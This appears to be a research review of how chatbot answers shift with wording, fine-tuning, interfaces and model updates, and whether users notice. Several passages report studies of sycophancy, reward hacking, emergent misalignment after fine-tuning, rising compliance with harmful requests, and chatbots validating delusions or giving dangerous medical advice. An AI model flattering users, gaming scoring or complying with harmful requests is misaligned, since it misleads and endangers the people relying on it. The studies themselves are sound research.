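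Training that has nothing to do with safety can also make a model's answers less stable. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four assistants, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on either insecure or secure computer code. Each model then played 100 different characters and rated 30 items from a morality questionnaire ten times per character, at a temperature of 0.1. Stability, measured as the inverse of the standard deviation across repeated answers, fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, which contains nothing harmful. This means the standard deviations were roughly 4 and 2.5 times as large as before.

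Unstable answers generally moved further after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. After secure code, about two-thirds or more of them moved by only one point on the six-point scale. After insecure code, between 49% and 74% moved by two points or more, depending on the model. These are differences between answers to identical prompts, so they don't measure sensitivity to wording. But they show that a drop in consistency after training doesn't prove that safety examples caused it. The most stable versions in the experiment were the models before this extra training, which were already tuned assistants.

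Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, report a similar result for safety scores. They fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions and gave them the same 440 unsafe requests five times. The scores generally varied more between runs after the fine-tuning than before. The random seed used in training also affected the scores. Copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in their seed complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through the same training data.

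This kind of luck also affects a comparison between one base model and one tuned model, and developers rarely release several runs of the same training. It is less clear which stage of training Fraser and colleagues' comparison covers. They describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but one of them, Mistral 7B v0.3, appears as a base model in *Refuse without Refusal*.

Assistant tuning can even protect a model from later damage. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately made several models sycophantic, then trained them to give answers consistent with their own. On average, this further training raised sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and lowered it by 0.2 points in the tuned versions. The experiment tested one artificially induced fault, not responses to paraphrases. The tuned versions had also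 received all the usual training that follows pretraining, so the protection can't be attributed to safety examples in particular. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning leaves a model generally more fragile.

### Training a model to agree with itself

If some training makes answers depend on wording, other training might remove the dependence. Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers to related prompts. It needs no answer key, because the model's own answers serve as the targets.

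In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) used consistency training to make GPT-3.5 less sycophantic. They first asked the model a plain multiple-choice question and saved its reasoning and answer. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested a particular answer, and trained the model to give the saved response to this longer prompt. The suggested answer was random and therefore sometimes right, so the model could only learn to ignore the suggestion, not to contradict it.

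Before the training, a user's wrong suggestion made GPT-3.5 choose that option 23 percentage points more often. After the training, the increase was 3 points, compared with 16 in a control model trained on its own answers to plain questions. The training also helped with influences it had not included. When a user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, the original model changed its answer 50% of the time, the control model 39% and the trained model 17%. Across eight such influences, the average effect fell from 43 points in the original model to 27 in the trained model and 38 in the control.

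This improvement did not extend to paraphrases. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten versions of each of 600 questions, checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same, and measured the entropy of each model's answers. Entropy is zero when all ten answers agree and rises as they spread over more options. A split of eight, one and one gives 0.92 bits, and a split of seven, two and one gives 1.16. GPT-3.5 scored 1.01 bits before the training and 1.10 after it. The control model also scored 1.10, so the slight rise, if it is more than noise, came from additional training in general rather than this method. GPT-4 without additional training scored 0.76, so lower values were possible.

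The failure makes sense because the model learned to ignore a user's suggestion, which is extra text, and a paraphrased question has no extra text to ignore. Chua and colleagues give this explanation for a different failure, in which the model's judgement of two texts still depended on their order. The training data also included paraphrased suggestions but no paraphrased questions. The experiment therefore shows that resistance to sycophancy does not transfer to rewording, but it did not test whether training directly on paraphrased questions would work.

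Such training would need a way to choose the target answer. Chua and colleagues had a plain version of each question, whose answer could serve as the target, but five paraphrases of a question about euthanasia include no plain version. If three draw support and two draw opposition, the developer has to decide which answer the model should learn. The developer can look up the answer to a factual question, but choosing a target for a contested one means choosing the model's stance, and choosing the majority answer would preserve whatever leaning the model already has. Ignoring the user can also be a mistake. After Chua and colleagues' training, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's errors exactly.

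Africa and Mani ran a larger study of the danger of choosing a bad target. They tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave in one of four ways. The seven included Chua and colleagues' method and a newer variant that matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its answers. To produce sycophancy, for instance, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it, then tested them on problems in which the user proposes a wrong one.

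Consistency training reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs, but reduced sycophancy in only 25%. If the training had no systematic effect, about 50% of runs would show a reduction. The variant that works on internal activations cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19. Chua and colleagues' method raised sycophancy by 10 points on average but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, a split that could be due to chance.

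The same method worked on GPT-3.5, and Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting points. An ordinary model usually answers the plain question without flattery, so training spreads a good answer to more prompts. Their models were already sycophantic, and the answers saved for training were often sycophantic too. They also suggest that faults that persist when the prompt changes slightly survive consistency training, while erratic ones average out. In support, they found that two sizes of Llama model produced training answers that differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

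They derive a more exact condition for methods that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, such as the one the model is most confident in. This selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers have it more often, and less common if they have it less often. The condition explains only some of the results. The score was only weakly related to the faults, and for reward hacking the training worked about as well without selection. Training on single, unselected answers hardly changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), while selecting the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8.

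The consistency training also made the models more compliant with harmful requests. Africa and Mani tested them on StrongREJECT, a measure of such compliance, before and after the training. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who used such training to make a model's stances more consistent would have to test its refusals again afterwards.

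## Variation observed in deployed chatbots

Most of the experiments above ran a model on the researchers' own machines or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts to a model and control settings such as temperature. Ordinary users instead open a website or an app, where the provider adds its own system prompt, filters, search and routing. Audits of these products can find differences between interfaces and between dates that a test of one fixed model would miss. But the audits usually keep the wording fixed, so most of the variation below is between answers to an identical prompt.

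### One model name, two scores

For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI) to rate three statements from 0, "completely unreliable", to 100, "fully supported by scientific consensus". The main statement follows the reasoning of Frank Salter, whose book *On Genetic Interests* is popular on the far right. According to this reasoning, people evolved to favour relatives, this preference extends to whole populations with common ancestry, and migration and mixing therefore create pressure to preserve distinct populations. Scarso and colleagues object that genetic variation within ethnic groups is comparable to the variation between them, so such groups are not extended families in any biological sense.

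The other two statements were controls. One summarised natural selection, and the other claimed that parents who build muscle through exercise have stronger children. Every model scored both correctly on every interface, averaging 95–100 for the first and 0–5 for the second. The prompt asked for a single integer with no explanation. The researchers repeated it 20 to 30 times through the API at temperature 0, and entered it by hand on the websites, starting a new chat each time.

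Grok's average scores for the main statement changed as follows:

| Date | Model name | Website | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

In February, visitors to the website usually got a score of 0, while companies using the API got about 75 from a model with the same name. Thirteen of the fifteen website runs gave 0 and the other two gave 40 and 42, so the average of 5.5 does not represent any individual answer.

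Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown because the website's slower reasoning versions of Grok gave moderate scores with explanations, while the default version gave bare zeros. In one run, the default version also answered 40 and then added a 0. However, the prompt had forbidden explanations, so a bare number was a correct response format. Zero is also a legitimate score, close to the models' scores for the statement about inherited muscle, and Grok on the website still rated natural selection near 100. An instruction to reject racial pseudo-science could have produced the same zeros.

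Grok was an extreme case. Of the eight models tested on both interfaces in February, five had gaps of less than 10 points, and GPT-5.2 scored 20.0 through the API and 20.6 on the website. The gaps went in both directions, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 21 points higher on the website. A gap can also reflect refusals rather than different ratings. In November, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all fifteen website runs but gave it 25 every time through the API.

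### Why outsiders cannot identify the cause

Grok's average score rose from 33 to 71 on the website but stayed the same through the API. Several changes could explain these scores, including a new system prompt. Between the first two rounds of testing, Musk reposted a claim, attributed to sources inside xAI, that the company had updated Grok's system prompts. Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of the update.

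A change of routing would fit equally well. Two weeks later, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, scored exactly 70 in every API run, so the website may have started sending prompts to it while still displaying the name Grok 4. Possible causes of the fall to 5.5 include a different system prompt, a filter, a change of routing and an updated model. The website's unknown temperature is a less likely cause, because the website and the API had almost the same average in November.

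Only the provider can separate these explanations, by changing one component while keeping the others fixed. Outsiders see the prompt, the answer and a model name, but two answers given under the same name may come from different systems.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, faced the same problem with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API model gpt-5-chat-latest points to the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT currently uses. But Kirgis and colleagues note that the two could differ in fine-tuning, system prompts, tools, safety filters or quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save computation). OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might route sensitive conversations to another model, and nothing indicated that the API did so.

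The study used 14 opening messages, many of which suggested mania or a belief in conspiracies. Another model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the chat interface. GPT-5 scored 1.95 through the API and 2.26 in the chat interface, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. The study gives good evidence that the interface affected harmful behaviour for GPT-4o, but no such evidence for GPT-5.

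Even the GPT-4o gap may come partly from OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, which Kirgis and colleagues used to reach the API. Scarso and colleagues had stopped using OpenRouter because scores obtained through it differed from those obtained through the providers' own APIs by up to 10 points.

### ChatGPT with and without search

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in, on 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and SafetyBench covers several kinds of safety question. One BBQ question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a taxi with an app and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that the text does not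 give enough information to tell.

The researchers asked each question three times in each of four settings. The share of questions for which the three answers were not all the same was:

| Setting | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| API, search off | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| Chat, search off | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| API, search on | 19.2% | 12.8% |
| Chat, search on | 21.2% | 8.4% |

Search had a clearer effect than the interface. It increased inconsistency in three of the four comparisons and decreased it in the fourth, SafetyBench in the chat interface. On BBQ, the gaps of about two percentage points between chat and API are no larger than random variation.

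Search also made the answers less accurate. On SafetyBench, for example, the API's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 80.6%, possibly because many of these questions do not need outside information. In the question about the grandfather, a search could turn up a stereotype about older people and phones, but not whether he was uncomfortable. Each new search may also find different pages, which adds another source of variation.

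Encarnación and colleagues compared pairs of answers to measure how much the interface contributes to disagreement. On BBQ without search, two API answers to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time, two chat answers 10.0%, and one answer from each 13.0%. Across both benchmarks, with and without search, using different interfaces added about 3 to 4 percentage points to the average disagreement within one interface, so two people using the same interface would still see most of the disagreement.

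These percentages come from multiple-choice tests designed to expose bias and unsafe judgement, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT users get contradictory answers. Users mostly ask open questions, often while logged in, and ChatGPT may take earlier conversations into account. Counting only the chosen options also misses differences in the reasons given. Without search, 39.1% of the API's SafetyBench responses contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the chat responses.

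### The same hypothesis ten times

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false, using the published finding as the answer key. They asked each question ten times in mid-2024, with GPT-3.5, and ten times in mid-2025, with GPT-5 mini. *Study shows inaccuracies, inconsistency in ChatGPT answers*, in Tri-Cities Business News, describes these as the free versions of ChatGPT.

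| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| All ten answers correct | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All ten answers wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Consistency | 80.2% | 86.8% |

Consistency here appears to be the share of hypotheses with ten identical answers, because it equals the sum of the two rows above it. By that measure, ChatGPT gave mixed answers for 13.2% of the hypotheses in 2025. The abstract calls consistency "poor" because more than a quarter of the hypotheses (27.1%) received at least one wrong answer. That figure includes the 13.9% that ChatGPT got wrong all ten times, which are consistent errors that asking again would not have exposed.

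The 13.2% is close to the lowest BBQ figure, but it comes from ten attempts rather than three, so comparing pairs of answers is fairer. Two of the ten answers picked at random would disagree for between 3% and 7% of the hypotheses, depending on how the mixed answers split. The corresponding range for BBQ is about 9% to 14%. GPT-5 mini was therefore probably more consistent on these hypotheses than GPT-5.3 Instant was on BBQ, though the tasks are too different to rank the models.

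Some of this consistency came from ChatGPT's tendency to answer "true". In 2025, it was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that research had not supported. Given its overall accuracy of 80%, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have been almost as accurate and perfectly consistent. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* says that ChatGPT was "only about 60% better than chance", but that figure compares it with a coin toss, which is too easy a standard when most of the hypotheses were supported.

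The paper's description of the procedure also doesn't specify whether each repetition began a new conversation. If some didn't, ChatGPT could have repeated its answers from earlier in the conversation, which would make it look more consistent.

### How far a system prompt can move political answers

The audits above could not isolate the effect of the system prompt. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) isolated it in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* by writing their own system prompts. In May 2026 they gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, a 70-item political questionnaire. Each model answered it ten times without a persona and ten times with each of 12 personas, which produced 63,700 responses. Each persona was about a paragraph of instructions that assigned the model a set of beliefs. The personas were economically left-wing, economically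 right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, with three strengths of each.

The choice of persona explained 88% of the variance in scores for economic issues and 93% for social issues. The choice of model explained 2.5% and 0.7%, respectively, and differences in how the models responded to particular personas explained another 8% and 5%.

These percentages depend heavily on how extreme the personas are, as Bućan and colleagues partly acknowledge. Variance grows with the square of distance, so if the personas had moved the economic scores only a sixth as far, and the differences between models had stayed the same, persona and model would have explained roughly equal shares. The researchers contrast their result with an earlier audit of 26 models, in which the model explained more than 90% of the variance. That audit varied the wording of the questionnaires but used no personas.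 The two results are compatible, because telling a model to be a hardline authoritarian changes its answers far more than rewording a question does.

A model that answers as an authoritarian after such an instruction is doing what it was asked, so the change is not an inconsistency in the ordinary sense. Part of the change came from models giving fewer neutral answers. They chose the neutral option for 38% of answers without a persona, compared with 2% under the most extreme left-wing persona. The result shows how much a system prompt can influence a model's political answers, but not how much the providers' own prompts do, because the researchers replaced the default prompt and used OpenRouter instead of the chat products.

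Providers change their prompts after releasing a model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, records that Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 19 November 2025, after both were available. The passage allows Claude to insist on kindness when a user is needlessly rude. This has little to do with politics, but a provider could make a similar prompt change to alter how a chatbot handles a disputed question.

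### Updates under the same name

Updates can change a chatbot's opinions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API. On an opinion survey, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of questions in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% to 7.0% changed, so the update had an effect well beyond chance.

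According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update released on 25 April 2025 validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began rolling it back three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings. Outsiders know the cause only because OpenAI published it. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch.

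Later that year, Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for the GPT-5 API with August results from the developer of the SpiralBench benchmark. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with a delusion, by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviour was more common. The results for GPT-4o were similar in both months, so a difference in testing procedure is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this a reversal at the same endpoint, but the endpoint's name ends in "latest", which means OpenAI can replace the model behind it at any time. Chen and colleagues could test the March and June 2023 versions side by side because those versions had fixed names, but such a test is impossible once the old version is gone.

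More recently, Grok's website score fell between late November 2025 and mid-February 2026, and Scarso and colleagues could not explain why. Such shifts may be less common in a chatbot's overall politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. But an overall score can stay steady while individual answers change, so this is weak evidence that the chatbots' positions on particular questions were stable.

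Updates also make it hard to measure the effect of wording in a live product. A researcher who gave Grok's website one version of the ethnonationalist statement in November and a paraphrase in February could have seen the score fall from about 72 to 0 and wrongly attributed the drop to the paraphrase. To avoid this mistake, a researcher would need to alternate the two wordings over the same days, ask each one many times, and use the same accounts for both in case the provider routes users differently. Scarso et al., Encarnación et al. and Cicek et al. all kept their wording fixed, so their audits cannot show how often rewording a question changes a deployed chatbot's answer.

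## Whether people notice that an answer has shifted

Researchers who audit a chatbot can ask it the same question hundreds of times, but a user normally types one wording and reads one answer, so they never see what another wording would have produced. Even a user who rephrases the question may see no conflict. In the earlier worked example, different wordings drew conflicting answers only 32% of the time. Repeating the same wording did so 21% of the time, so a conflict that did appear after rephrasing could easily be due to chance.

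Noticing a shift can mean three things: seeing that two answers conflict, suspecting from a single answer that another wording would have produced a different one, or recognising that an answer has influenced one's own view. A person may be able to do one of these but not another. For example, someone could easily spot a contradiction between two answers shown side by side and still have no idea how much either had swayed them.

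Most of the experiments below concern the third ability. None showed people two paraphrases of a question with the answer to each and asked whether the stance had changed, so they don't directly measure how often users would notice a stance flip.

### Contradictory advice on a moral dilemma

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) first collected contradictory answers from ChatGPT. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against, and the researchers kept three of each. They don't report repeating any wording, so the contradictions could have come from the wording or from sampling variation.

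A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents and randomly assigned each to one of 24 conditions. Every participant read one of the six answers and then judged one of two dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the "bridge" dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger in front of it. Half of the conditions attributed the advice to ChatGPT, and the other half attributed the same text to a moral advisor.

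The advice affected judgements in both dilemmas. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), gives percentages for the bridge dilemma. When ChatGPT's advice favoured the sacrifice, 63% of participants thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% when the advice was against it. For the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. The 2023 paper describes the two sources as having almost the same effect, but the gap was 38 percentage points for ChatGPT and 55 for the advisor, and the difference only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot may have weakened its influence, but clearly didn't remove it.

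These results cover only the 767 participants (41%) who later correctly identified both their advisor and the side it had taken. The other 59% got at least one of these wrong within minutes of reading a short text. Some of them were probably rushing through a paid survey. But a user who can't remember which side the first answer took won't notice when a second answer takes the other side, so forgetting could be a major reason people miss a flip.

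### Whether participants recognised the influence

Krügel and colleagues then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said they would. The 38-point gap between the two groups means that the advice changed the judgement of at least 19% of participants on average, whatever they would have said without it. About 20% of participants across the whole experiment said their judgement would have been different, so the share who admitted an influence is not obviously too low.

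The better evidence is that the judgements participants said they would have made without the advice still differed depending on which advice they had read. This was true in both dilemmas and for both sources. If people could recognise and remove the influence, these judgements would have been the same. The gap shrank measurably only for the moral advisor's advice on the bridge dilemma. Participants who had read ChatGPT's advice showed no clear sign of correcting for it, although with roughly 100 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small correction.

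Participants expected other people to be easier to sway. They estimated that only 67% of the others would have made the same judgement without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the rest. The experiment is good evidence that people had little insight into how one answer affected them, but it did not test whether they would have noticed a contradiction, because each person saw only one side.

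### What later advice experiments add

The 2025 follow-up, which the researchers ran in May 2023, tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible for its influence. They took one answer for the sacrifice and one against, and removed the supporting argument for half of the participants. Among 1,269 people who passed the same checks, the share who would push the stranger was:

| Source of the advice | Advice for / against, with argument | Advice for / against, without argument |
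|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% / 27% | 77% / 23% |
| Moral advisor | 75% / 18% | 78% / 19% |

Removing the argument made no statistically detectable difference to how readily people followed the recommendation, so they probably weren't examining the reasoning very closely. That would make the second ability, suspecting an inconsistency from one answer, harder to exercise, because users could miss weak reasoning that might suggest the answer was arbitrary.

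Neither experiment included a group without advice, so neither shows which kind of advice moved people. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added this baseline in Japan. Without advice, 50.5% of 111 people approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people received advice on one of four decisions. Advice moved judgements about diverting the trolley in both directions but had no significant effect on judgements about pushing the stranger, where the American experiments had found gaps of 38 points or more.

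Sample size can't explain this, because Ikeda had more than 100 people per condition and would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. Ikeda suggests that Japanese participants may have been harder to persuade to do something so unpleasant. The advice was also different, since GPT-4 wrote it on request for each side. Ikeda describes no check that participants remembered the advice, so the sample may include many who paid little attention to it. The baseline is also not ideal, because it comes from a separate survey in which each person completed several tasks.

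The influence extended beyond moral questions. In one task, participants chose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Advice to choose the man made people choose him more often, but advice to choose the woman had little effect, perhaps because nearly four-fifths already preferred her.

Ikeda also examined which people are most easily influenced, counting participants as influenced if their answer differed from the one they said they would have given without advice. By this measure, people who worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to be influenced, while trust in AI made no difference. But the measure relies on participants' own reports, and the American results suggest that such reports are a poor guide to who was actually influenced. People who worry about wrong decisions may simply be more willing to admit that the advice changed their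 answer.

According to Krügel and colleagues, by the time of the follow-up paper ChatGPT recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took a side. Researchers can still get OpenAI's models to take one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, sent GPT-4o the same switch-dilemma prompt 1,000 times through the API and told it to answer only "yes" or "no". It said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and mostly avoided the question in the rest. Two people who sent that prompt would get opposite answers about 25% of the time. A newer reasoning model, o1-mini, said yes 99.2% of the time.

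A user who asked both models the same question could therefore get different answers. Pfeffer and colleagues argue that people trust ChatGPT as a brand and do not distinguish between its versions, so they may accept a new stance without much thought. That is plausible, but the study had no human participants and didn't test this claim.

### When the model moves during a conversation

A long conversation should make a shift easier to notice, because the earlier and later positions are on the same screen. Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 people for *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Each participant considered one of 50 controversial topics. A control group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side.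 In half of these debates, the model also received personal information about the participant.

People's opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale after debating the standard chatbot and 0.93 after debating the personalised one. The control group's opinions moved by 0.75 points, so the debates added little, and the differences were not statistically significant. The model's stated position moved further, by 1.19 and 1.48 points respectively. On average, it became more neutral but did not switch to the participant's side.

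Jiang and colleagues asked participants afterwards how the AI's initial stance compared with their own and how similar the two were at the end. This allows an indirect estimate of whether participants noticed the model changing its position, which they were not asked directly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people perceived much less convergence than actually occurred.

The comparison is difficult because participants rated similarity on a nine-point scale, while the measured gap uses a five-point one. As a share of each scale's full range, the estimated convergence was:

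| Chatbot | Measured | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44% | 29% |
| Personalised | 48% | 36% |

On this reading, participants noticed most of the shift but underestimated its size. For the personalised chatbot, the statistical uncertainty is large enough that they may not have underestimated it. The researchers also measured the model's final stance by prompting it to rate its opinion after the conversation, while participants judged the replies they had read. If a model politely conceded a few points in its replies but then gave a much more neutral rating, participants would appear to have underestimated the shift even if they had judged the replies accurately.

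Participants also rated how sycophantic the chatbot was, from 1 to 9. According to the paper, more than half reported sycophantic tendencies, but that includes everyone who chose 5, the neutral midpoint, or higher. The averages were slightly below neutral, at 4.6 for the standard chatbot and 4.4 for the personalised one. People seem to have noticed the chatbot moving towards their position without seeing this as flattery. They may have been right, since conceding a good point isn't flattery.

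### Opposite medical advice

An unnoticed shift can be more dangerous in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, then chose what care to seek and named the conditions that might be responsible.

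The randomised comparison tested whether chatbots helped people. Those with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models did far better when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly, identifying a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

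The evidence about wording comes from the transcripts. Two users described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, both had started from the same details, which were a bad headache, sensitivity to light and a stiff neck. Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences".

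One pair of conversations can't establish that. The researchers call it an extreme case, and they don't report sending each message several times to see how much the advice varied by chance. They closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, so if both users were in that sample, they were talking to different models. The models date from 2024. In the article that CNA reprinted, OpenAI says it has since retired its model from the study and that its current models answer health questions much better.

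The pair does show how well ordinary use hides a contradiction. Neither user saw the other's conversation, so the one who received the dangerous advice had no second answer to compare it with. Participants also struggled to judge the suggestions they did see. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct, and participants' final answers were only slightly better, at about 39%. One participant reasoned that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another apparently withheld some details on purpose and used them later to test the chatbot's suggestions. This is a sensible check, but few people are likely to think of it.

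### People's own sensitivity to wording

People may judge whether a changed answer is a contradiction partly by how much their own answers change. In the studies by Moore and colleagues and by Ceron and colleagues, people were fairly consistent across paraphrases, and the best models were about as consistent. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) makes a broader comparison. People and five open models labelled texts for offensiveness or emotion, following either a basic instruction or one of nine variants. The variants included typing errors, reordered labels and requests to take care.

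The average divergence from the answers to the basic instruction was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Most of the human score is probably noise, so the gap may not mean that people are more sensitive. Each text had only ten human labels per instruction, compared with 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. When the researchers changed only a conjunction in the offensiveness instruction, people still scored 0.31, while the models scored between 0.03 and 0.10. The spread across variants, which is more informative, was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the models' answers depended much more on which change the researchers made.

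Five of the nine variants significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, including one that only reversed the order of the labels, and three changed their emotion labels. The significance test treats all the labels as independent even though each person labelled about 20 texts, so some of these effects may be weaker than they appear. Li and colleagues gave each instruction to different people, so the study shows how wording affects groups, not how often one person would reverse an answer. It also doesn't cover opinions or advice. The study suggests that some sensitivity to wording is normal in people, but that the models react more unevenly.

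### How to test detection directly

An experiment could test whether people notice a shift by showing them pairs of paraphrased questions with a model's answers and asking whether its position had changed. Many of the pairs should contain no change. Suppose participants report a change in 70% of the pairs that contain one and in 50% of those that don't. They catch most changes, but largely because they report changes so often. If only one pair in ten contained a change, about 87% of their reports would be false alarms. Participants should also say whether the two questions ask the same thing, because someone who thinks they don't has no reason to object to different answers.

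Testing the second ability requires a different task. After reading one answer, participants could estimate how likely the model is to change its position if someone rewords the question, and researchers could compare these estimates with the measured rate. This would test user calibration, which is how closely people's expectations of a model match its actual behaviour. A well-calibrated user would know which answers to check with a second wording, even if they couldn't predict what position the next answer would take.

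## Methods for showing users that a stance has shifted

Users rarely notice a shift on their own, so a product has to make it visible. It can resubmit the question in different words, display measurements from inside the model, or have the model report its own uncertainty. Researchers and providers can also publish their test results. Consistency training, by contrast, reduces shifts but does not reveal the ones that remain.

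Most experiments on these methods used material other than paraphrased questions, such as image descriptions or documents with false claims, so their results apply only partly to stance flips.

### Asking in several wordings and showing the answers

The most direct method is for software to reword the user's question, send each version to the model in a new conversation, and show where the answers agree and conflict. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a prototype close to this, which can reword questions for blind and low-vision people who rely on AI to describe images. In one of their examples, about the clothes in a photo, Gemini's answer to "Do they match?" was that they don't really match, but its answer to "Do they go well with each other?" was that they were a fairly standard casual combination.

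In their experiment, however, the researchers kept the wording fixed to avoid confusing participants. They collected three descriptions of each image from each of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fifteen people examined nine images chosen for their ambiguity. Each person saw a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and a summary for the rest. The summary listed agreements, disagreements and details that only one model had mentioned, and came with a merged description that included the variants. Participants had four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed unreliable.

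| Result | One description | List of nine | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Claims correctly flagged as false or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People with the summary flagged 4.9 times as many claims as people with one description. False alarms rose from 5 to 13, but their share of the flagged factual claims fell from 22% to 13%. The increase in correct flags is harder to interpret, because nine descriptions gave participants more errors to find than one did. Chen and colleagues don't report how many errors each display contained, so the 4.9-fold increase can't be read as an increase in the detection rate.

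The summary was not clearly better than the list at helping people find errors, but 11 of the 15 participants ranked it first. Thirteen said the list gave them too much to process, which is a particular problem for people who use screen readers, because they have to hear the descriptions one after another.

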